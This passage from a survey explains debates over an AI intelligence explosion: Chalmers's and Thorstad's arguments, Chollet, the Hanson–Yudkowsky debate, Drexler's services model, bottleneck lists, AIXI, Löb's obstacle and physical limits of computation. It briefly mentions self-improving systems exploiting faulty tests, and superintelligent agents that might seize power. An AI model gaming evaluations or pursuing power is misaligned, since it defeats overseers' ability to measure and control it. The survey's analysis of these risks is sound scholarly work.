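Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10% gain in intelligence to produce breakthroughs that lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next round, and he points out that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. The example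 does very little to support a claim about dozens of successive rounds.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

Another difficulty is that "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore also gives a version that does not mention intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. If other abilities do not rise with it, programming ability could explode while they improve little. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion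 interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

It was still unclear in 2026 what recursive self-improvement would lead to. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable. The members' proposals ranged from fixing security holes to ensuring that the AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer concluded that they were imagining different outcomes: a stronger version of today's digital systems, machines that act independently in the physical world, or an intelligence whose concepts people could not grasp at all. He was unsure how anyone would argue that one of these was more likely than another.

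### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's destiny. He warns that rapid growth often does not last. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

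This hypothesis is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion. Thorstad gives an example of growth too slow for an explosion: if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is fast enough for Chalmers's conclusion, which only requires growth over decades. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken Bostrom's position more than Chalmers's, since Bostrom expected the rise to take between minutes and a few years.

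He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Growth this fast, sustained for this long, would be extraordinary, so people should consider it improbable without strong evidence. This argument can show at most that the feedback premise is unsupported, and it is weaker against more modest claims. The claim that research will speed up tenfold, for example, needs less evidence than Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles within eight months and approaches infinity at eighteen months.

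Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them. This is a positive reason to doubt the feedback premise, but it does not show that the premise is false, because research can still accelerate while ideas get harder to find if effort grows quickly enough to compensate.

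Thorstad also uses bottlenecks to argue against the feedback premise. In his example, nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, so the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The example supports only the weaker claim, because research at ten times the normal speed would fit five years of progress into six months, which would count as an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

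Physical constraints affect both how far AI could improve and whether its improvements would speed up further ones. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that growth will eventually slow. That is surely right, but it could happen only after AI is well above the human level. The difficulty of making better chips also matters little to a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips.

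His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

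Here Thorstad runs into the same problem of scale as Chalmers. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year therefore makes linear progress in rating but exponential progress in the ratio of its expected score to that of a fixed opponent. Thorstad's objection shows that defenders of the feedback premise need to specify a scale and give a reason to think that gains on it translate into better AI research. However, the objection cannot show that the premise is false unless Thorstad also specifies a scale.

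Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more damaging. In Bostrom's formula, if recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement) is constant and the system's own efforts drive its improvement, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. To support this, he supposes that capacity has been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which he considers close to the historical record. Thorstad replies that by 2014 the same rate of progress in chips required about eighteen times as much research as in 1971, which makes the historical record evidence against falling recalcitrance.

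Thorstad says that his objections do not show that an explosion is physically impossible, but that they place the burden of argument on its advocates. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further, writing that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". His five objections give good reasons to doubt very fast and very long growth, but much weaker reasons to doubt a few years of rapid progress that then levels off, so they do not establish this stronger claim.

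The published replies concentrate on that more modest possibility. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, but they also defend the strong version with machine-learning data and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another assessment of the philosophers' criticisms, takes a similar position. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that a short burst of self-improvement large enough to matter for safety is credible.

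A critic of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper questioned whether twice the computing power would provide twice the research effort, since copies of one AI system are identical, whereas newly hired people bring different ideas and training. One author replied that if a laboratory could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava, the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to settle for weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few Avas would be useful but thought that a company full of them would be a "groupthink factory". They disagree about very large numbers of copies, the range that matters if companies can run millions of artificial researchers.

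### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to the idea of intelligence that Good's argument relies on. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always tied to a body and an environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve exceptional things, which suggested to him that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. He argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. It takes a civilisation to build an AI, and Chollet saw no reason why one AI should be able to replace that civilisation.

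Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. In a reply published the following month, Yudkowsky pointed out that real-world problems are a small and orderly subset of these, and that human brains handle a much wider range of problems than chimpanzee brains do. This rebuts Chollet's use of the theorem but does not answer the rest of his argument. A brilliant machine with no tools, data or collaborators might achieve very little, so his argument weakens the power premise for an isolated system. It has much less force against a system with internet access, laboratories and a million copies of itself.

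Chollet's second argument was that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science is one of them, since discoveries provide the instruments and methods for further discoveries. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet Chollet judged that science advances at a roughly constant pace. As a field grows, the remaining problems get harder, and training and coordination take more time.

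Yudkowsky answered that scientists' brains stayed the same throughout. Discoveries have improved scientists' tools but have not made scientists much more intelligent, whereas Good had in mind advances that make the researcher more intelligent. Science and AI research do differ in this way, but such feedback might still not be enough to overcome the frictions Chollet describes. Chollet's claim that progress is linear also requires a unit of scientific progress, and there is no agreed one.

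### One system or a whole economy

If civilisation is what improves, it matters whether a single AI project could break away from it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both expected machine intelligence to bring very rapid change (Hanson thought the world economy might come to double in weeks or months), but they disagreed over where the improvement would happen.

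Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to happen inside one system. He argued that a few deep insights could produce an AI that improved its own design, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. A small team might therefore go from an unremarkable program to overwhelming superiority before anyone else could react. His main evidence was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain made an enormous difference to what the species could do.

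Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from many small innovations, and that each project produces only a fraction of those it uses. Projects buy from and copy one another and hire one another's staff, so they tend to advance together. Farming and industry each greatly accelerated growth, and although the pioneers did well, no small group left the rest of the world behind.

The disagreement is therefore about how concentrated the important discoveries are and how quickly they spread. Analogies could not settle this, because each man had chosen one that suited his case. New evidence did not settle it either. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players at Go within days of training, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, and Hanson replied that success at one narrow game is little evidence of general ability. By 2026, Conitzer could name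 four new companies working on recursive self-improvement, in addition to the largest AI companies. This looks more like the many competitors Hanson described than the lone team Yudkowsky described, though one competitor could still pull ahead.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, questions whether an intelligence explosion has to produce an agent. He starts from how companies actually make AI, through research and development made up of many separate tasks. As AI systems take over more of those tasks, AI technology improves faster and faster. The improvement is spread across a network of specialised services, including services that develop new services, so no single program has to rewrite itself. People could have superintelligent translation, engineering and planning without any one system that acts on the world to pursue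 its own goals.

Drexler accepts the feedback premise and calls automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He objects to a further step in Bostrom's version of the argument, from superintelligent ability to a superintelligent agent that might seize power. He also lists dangers that would remain in a world of AI services, including bad actors who use the services and developers who use them to build dangerous agents.

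The services might not stay separate, however. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the fully automated companies they envisage could act as group agents, with goals that no member has. Drexler shows that superintelligence does not have to be a single agent, but whether it becomes one depends on what people find profitable to build.

### DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues compiled a list in 2026 that includes most of the obstacles raised in these debates, along with factors that might counter each one.

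| Possible bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| **Data:** developers run out of good new training data | Synthetic data, simulations, and data that AI systems generate through practice |
| **Resources:** money, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient methods, new infrastructure |
| **Current paradigm:** large pretrained neural networks cannot reach AGI | Further research, with help from existing AI |
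| **Harder research:** each advance takes more effort | AI that needs fewer experiments and finds better hypotheses |
| **Human abstractions:** systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Large collectives of AI systems, or training through interaction with the world |
| **Evaluation:** nobody can measure general ability above the human level quickly enough | AI that writes tests and helps human judges |
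| **Deliberate slowdown:** accidents, public anger or regulation hold AI back | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it. Nearly all of the technical remedies depend on AI becoming more useful, so they work only if the feedback premise is at least partly true. The remedies could still work, but someone who doubts the premise will also doubt most of the right-hand column.

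The bottleneck they quantify most is the growing difficulty of research. They note that an eighteenfold increase in human researchers took decades. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. They admit that this covers only the thinking and not the experiments. The tenfold figure includes a factor of about 2.5 from rising investment, without which the increase would take closer to two years. Another factor of three comes from better algorithms, so the estimate depends on algorithm research remaining productive, which is part of what is in dispute.

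They illustrate the problem of human abstractions with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as it gets now, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity. There is far too little text from that period to run the experiment, and a person with the same reading would presumably fail too. More practically, they argue that new concepts have to be checked against the physical world, where chemical reactions and biological processes take time no matter how fast the AI thinks.

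They concede that the remedy only partly solves the problem of evaluation. AI can produce more tests, but designing one that measures general ability beyond the human level, while keeping the systems safe, remains unsolved. In experiments, self-improving systems have readily exploited faulty tests.

Unlike the other obstacles, a deliberate slowdown depends on what people decide rather than on what is technically possible. In 2010, Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or active opposition, was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might try to block the research because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

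## Mathematical limits on intelligent agents

Chalmers and Thorstad both had to work without an agreed scale for intelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed one candidate in 2007, a measure with a provable maximum. A theorem about that maximum, or about what programs can compute, applies to every future machine that meets its assumptions, but it is hard to judge whether real machines meet them.

### A score with a maximum

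Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent chooses actions, and its environment returns observations and rewards. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. The agent is π, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights add up to no more than 1, and so no agent can score above 1.

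The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives the simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then evaluates every possible course of action up to some horizon and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it seeks information exactly when the information should lead to more reward later.

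AIXI is optimal only on average, and only under the weights it gives to possible environments. Suppose one environment has lasting reward behind its left door and nothing behind its right, and another has the reverse. If the first choice is final and there are no clues to which environment it is, no agent can do well in both.

The average also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", that determines how long each description is. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can initially assign such a high probability to exploration leading to disaster that it never explores. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) builds on Leike and Hutter's result and proposes a different upper bound, for systems with a finite vocabulary.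 Under this bound, the best learner prefers the least specific rule that fits its examples. Bennett's proof treats all tasks as equally likely, but this is also a choice of weights and is no easier to justify.

No computer can run AIXI, because doing so would require determining which of infinitely many programs reproduce its observations, and no general method can identify the programs that run forever without producing an answer. Other programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence. AIXI's hypotheses also include only computable things, so it cannot model itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with this limitation.

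### Can something bounded explode?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examined the objection that an intelligence explosion is impossible if intelligence has a maximum. He considered a world that consists only of chess, where the perfect strategy is to search every line of play to the end. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. In practice, programs can approach perfect play without reaching it.

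Hutter then imagined a program whose intelligence rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1, meaning perfect play, at time 1. On this scale, there is no intelligence explosion. But someone could measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), where I is its intelligence on the first scale. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the measure goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Its moves are the same whichever scale is used. Hutter found the first scale more natural, but added that among nearly perfect agents a tiny difference in score might decide which one survives, much as a split second decides a race.

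The assumption that machines could become much more intelligent than people depends on how far people are below the maximum on the Legg–Hutter scale. Hutter doubted that humans are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but he could not rule it out. Nobody has calculated a person's Legg–Hutter score, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

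Hutter also warned against confusing speed with intelligence. If an agent and everything around it run twice as fast, the agent makes the same decisions and notices no change. He thought an intelligence explosion was implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improved. This comes close to denying that a software intelligence explosion is possible, but he gave no proof or estimate to support his view.

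### What learning requires

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Chollet used to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, show that all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given the same weight. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version, for search methods that never try the same option twice, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Similar results hold for learning. Suppose a program has seen many labelled pictures and must label two more as "cat" or "dog". If all four combinations of labels are equally likely regardless of the earlier pictures and their labels, every method labels one of the two correctly on average.

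Under the assumption of equal weights, the past carries no information about the future. Human intelligence would be useless in such a world too, so the theorem gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level. It does show that no learner can succeed without some assumption about the world. AIXI's assumption is that simple environments are more probable.

Legg proved a more demanding limit in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). If a computable predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every bit sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate, the predictor must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. This is because, for any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one it predicts. A program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate this sequence, so every simple predictor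 fails on some fairly simple sequence.

Strong general predictors therefore have to be complex. Legg also proved that, beyond some level of complexity, a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, even when it is. However, he showed that suitable predictors exist for every n, so his result doesn't put a ceiling on predictive power. Today's largest networks can hold trillions of bits, and they only need to predict the sequences that occur in the world, not every sequence of a given complexity.

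### Problems that no program can solve

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. In a related result five years earlier, Kurt Gödel had proved that in any consistent formal system that has computable axioms and covers basic arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved within the system.

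These theorems would not apply to a machine that could compute things a Turing machine cannot. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that physics rules such a machine out. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics describes every physical system. Quantum computers can simulate quantum systems, and ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, so an ordinary computer can simulate any physical machine, although this may take exponentially longer. The argument rests on current physics and is not a proof, but there is no good evidence against it.

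A superintelligence would therefore face the same barriers as any other program. People face them too, unless human minds do something uncomputable, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed and few researchers believe. If the limits apply equally to people and machines, they are no reason to expect machine intelligence to level off near the human level. The theorems also concern methods that must be right in every case. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs will eventually stop running, and a more intelligent system could presumably do so for more programs.

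### Problems that take too long

Many problems in scheduling, routing and design are solvable in principle but NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. If a method takes 2^n steps for n variables, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. Extra computing power or a faster mind therefore helps very little when the number of steps grows this quickly.

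Genewein and colleagues reply that these are usually worst-case bounds and that approximate solutions often do well in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of points, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a chip. For some problems, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard in the worst case. But nobody has shown that AI research or the pursuit of power requires solving the worst cases.

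Many finer estimates of how hard problems are relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture proposed in 1999 that appears to have been disproved in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. More exactly, as stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), for some constant c above zero, no deterministic algorithm solves every case in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring a factor that is polynomial in the input's length.

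OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had found a faster algorithm. Anthropic released a nearly identical proof hours later and dated its model's discovery to the same day as OpenAI's, 16 October, as GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported. The algorithm takes about

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c, which is what a refutation requires.

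In the revised version of their report, Genewein and colleagues call these results candidate refutations. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, software that verifies formal proofs. OpenAI also arranged for a group of experts to study its proof. The group was led by Ryan Williams and two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. The three wrote that their participation should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The verdict was still pending on 7 November, according to the headline of *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

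ETH is very probably false, and specialists had mostly stopped waiting for further confirmation. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on the Computational Complexity blog dated 28 October 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, which matter as much as the Lean check because people can read them. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues treat the refutation as settled in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SETH* (2026), whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still refers to it as a claim.

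This changes little about what machines can do. The new algorithm does not settle whether P = NP. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent in its running time for a million variables would be about 970,000, compared with about 390,000 for older 3-SAT algorithms. On those assumptions, it would overtake them only when the number of variables exceeded the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brunner and colleagues also show that most of the lower bounds derived from ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. These weaker bounds follow from a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for inputs of length L and any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm is not fast enough to violate it. But the episode shows that AI can remove a supposed limit that nobody had proved, so forecasters should put more weight on theorems than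 on conjectures, however many papers rely on the conjectures.

### Predicting oneself and one's rivals

Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) shows that for any device that observes, predicts or remembers, there is some question about the world that it cannot reliably answer, however much computing power it has and whatever the laws of physics are. The result generalises a puzzle in which someone asks a machine that answers only yes or no whether its next answer will be "no", and either answer is wrong. The paper also shows that two devices that can be set up independently of each other cannot both predict each other infallibly.

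This result makes precise the common argument that an agent cannot completely foresee its own choices. It rules out only infallibility, so a device could still be right about everything except a few contrived questions. Imperfect prediction can also be useful, since people predict one another well enough to drive in heavy traffic.

The limit matters more in practice between rivals. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability, wins half the time on average against any opponent who cannot see the coin in advance, however intelligent. Few real conflicts are so simple, and a more intelligent rival may find ways to change the game. Chaos and the physical limits of computers restrict prediction further, even when nobody is trying to be unpredictable.

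### The best program for a given machine

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is a poor standard for a real machine. Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposed bounded optimality as a more realistic standard, after finding problems with three others. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once, which is impossible if working out that action takes time. An agent that eventually reaches the right answer is possible but may be useless, like a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. Choosing the best amount of thought for each decision doesn't solve the problem either, since that choice also takes thought.

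In "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compare whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the environments it faces. They constructed such programs for simple cases, including a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. For harder cases, they defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine.

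Any particular machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, called the bounded-optimal program, must be the best. If the hardware stays fixed, a software intelligence explosion must therefore end at or before that program. This is probably the most relevant limit in the theory, because it applies to computers that exist. Nobody knows how much better the best program for a modern data centre would be than the programs running there now.

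Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that this kind of ceiling makes an explosion unlikely. He started from Bostrom's formula and noted that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. If it rises in proportion, it cancels out the system's own growing effort, and intelligence eventually grows linearly. The conclusion depends on assuming a proportional rise. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, for example, intelligence eventually grows with the square of time.

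Benthall then tried to work out how recalcitrance behaves for prediction, a task he thought any intelligent system must get better at. He modelled the predictor as a Bayesian reasoner, which can improve in four ways.

| What could improve | Benthall's limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** of its calculations | A perfect Bayesian update | Exact updates are impractical for most large problems, so approximations may have far to go |
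| **Speed** of its calculations | The speed of the hardware | How much of that speed existing algorithms waste |
| **Prior** beliefs | The system cannot improve them by thought alone | Researchers, human or artificial, can use experiments to find learning methods that suit the world better |
| **Data** | No fixed limit, but the system must interact with the world to get more | How quickly it could collect useful data |

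Benthall's model shows that a program that gets no new data or hardware cannot keep improving its predictions for ever by editing itself. This limits a machine working in isolation, but an AI company has laboratories, customers and new chips, and the model leaves unknown how hard it is to obtain more data and hardware. Benthall's abstract rejects the possibility of Bostrom's scenario, but in the paper itself he admits, more accurately, that his argument is not decisive.

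### Self-improvement with proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced in 2003, is the most rigorous design for a program that rewrites itself. It starts with a description of its own code and hardware, some axioms about its environment and a measure of success. While one part of the program works on its tasks, another searches for a proof that a specific rewrite would bring more expected success than leaving the code alone and continuing the search. When the program finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

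Each rewrite is optimal in the sense that the machine has already proved that making the change now is preferable to waiting for a better one, so it needs no further layer of reasoning about the decision. But this guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct, and the machine might search for a billion years before finding its first useful proof. Gödel's theorem also implies that it may never find proofs for some changes that would help. Builders of working systems inspired by the design have replaced proofs with tests.

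A system that requires proof has a further difficulty when it builds a successor as capable as itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is acceptable, and that is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve building it without foreseeing every action the successor will take, the agent must know that whatever the successor proves in T is true.

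Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents an agent that relies on proofs in a formal system T from proving that a successor using T will reach only true conclusions. By the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true", then T can already prove the statement itself. If T could prove that conditional for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and could therefore prove that 0 = 1. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on. Researchers have since proposed several ways around the obstacle, such as reasoning with probabilities.

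The obstacle posed by Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand mathematical certainty in advance. Engineers never have that certainty when they release new software. AI could therefore improve itself quickly despite the theorem, but the theorem is a much greater concern for people who want proof that each generation will keep the goals of the last.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected obstacles to self-improvement, from the physical limits of computers to the problem of self-trust. One comes from Matt Mahoney, who considered a program that rewrites itself repeatedly with no outside input. Anyone could reproduce its millionth version by running the first version and counting to a million. The millionth version therefore has at most about 20 bits more Kolmogorov complexity than the first, plus a small overhead. Combined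 with Legg's result, this means such a program can't turn itself from a weak general predictor into a strong one.

However, complexity and ability are different. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line if it had enough time. A self-improving program could become enormously faster, and therefore far more useful, with almost no change in its complexity. Mahoney's argument also excludes new information, which systems that learn from the world take in constantly.

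### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, look for a lower limit, which a system must reach before self-improvement can last. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but machines above some level of complexity can build others at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann linked that level to self-reproduction, for which a machine needs a complete description of itself that it can both copy and follow.

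Zhang and colleagues propose that the equivalent for AI is introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own program and use the result to change that program. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with access to their own source code exist. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep modifying itself recursively without outside help.

The paper proves two main results about an idealised program. If the program has the introspective structure, it can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. Conversely, if a finite, self-contained program can deliberately modify every part of itself, it must contain a full description of itself and a way to run that description. Neither result shows that the changes make the program better, and the paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an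 improvement. On a related question, however, Fox found that Rice's theorem, a standard source of such impossibility results, does not in general prevent a procedure from deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as intelligence.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from published experiments that current language models have only partial introspection. A model can often estimate whether it will answer a question correctly, but there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text a model can process at once. They present this conclusion as an assessment of the evidence, and it does not follow from Kleene's theorem.

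Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to self-contained programs. An AI company already stores the complete code and weights of its models outside the models, along with tools for testing and retraining them. An AI system working there as a researcher could improve its successor without being able to simulate itself, just as human researchers improve AI without a complete description of their own brains.

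## Physical limits and the limits of prediction

Every AI system runs on a physical machine that takes up space, uses energy and gives off heat, so physics sets limits that no rewriting of code can get around. Human brains obey the same limits, so the headroom premise depends on how far brains and computers are below those limits today.

### Four limits on computing

Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits on any computer. The most familiar is that no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip, and a signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to follow the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet. A person would hardly notice that delay, but a system that thought a million times faster than a person could do more than 18 hours' worth of human thinking while it waited. A very fast system would therefore have to be compact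 or have slow communication between its parts.

Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics, is the maximum speed at which a computer of a given mass can process information. For one kilogram it is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second, assuming all the mass counts as energy for computing. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The best AI chips perform roughly 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, so both limits are too far away to help forecast when progress will slow.

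Landauer's principle is more useful, because chips are much closer to it. Whenever a computer erases a bit of information, it must release heat of at least

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compare this bound with real chips. They estimate that chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 10^−13 joules, which is about 35 million times Landauer's bound for one bit. But a single operation erases several bits. It turns two numbers into one, so with 8-bit numbers it loses at least eight bits, and intermediate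 steps lose a few more. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic, because a conventional circuit for multiplying two numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the gap would be only a factor of about 35,000. But Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers avoid erasing it, so they could in principle use less energy than the bound, though nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

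### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues also estimated how far effective computing power could grow through better software, better chips and more chips. They ignored regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 orders of magnitude | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 2 with the current kind of chip, about 6 in total | An estimate by the research group Epoch, then Landauer's bound |
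| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises total energy 3,000-fold; then panels in space capture the Sun's whole output |

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude with energy collected on Earth and 33 with all of the Sun's energy. A software intelligence explosion would be limited to existing chips, so it could use only the first 13.

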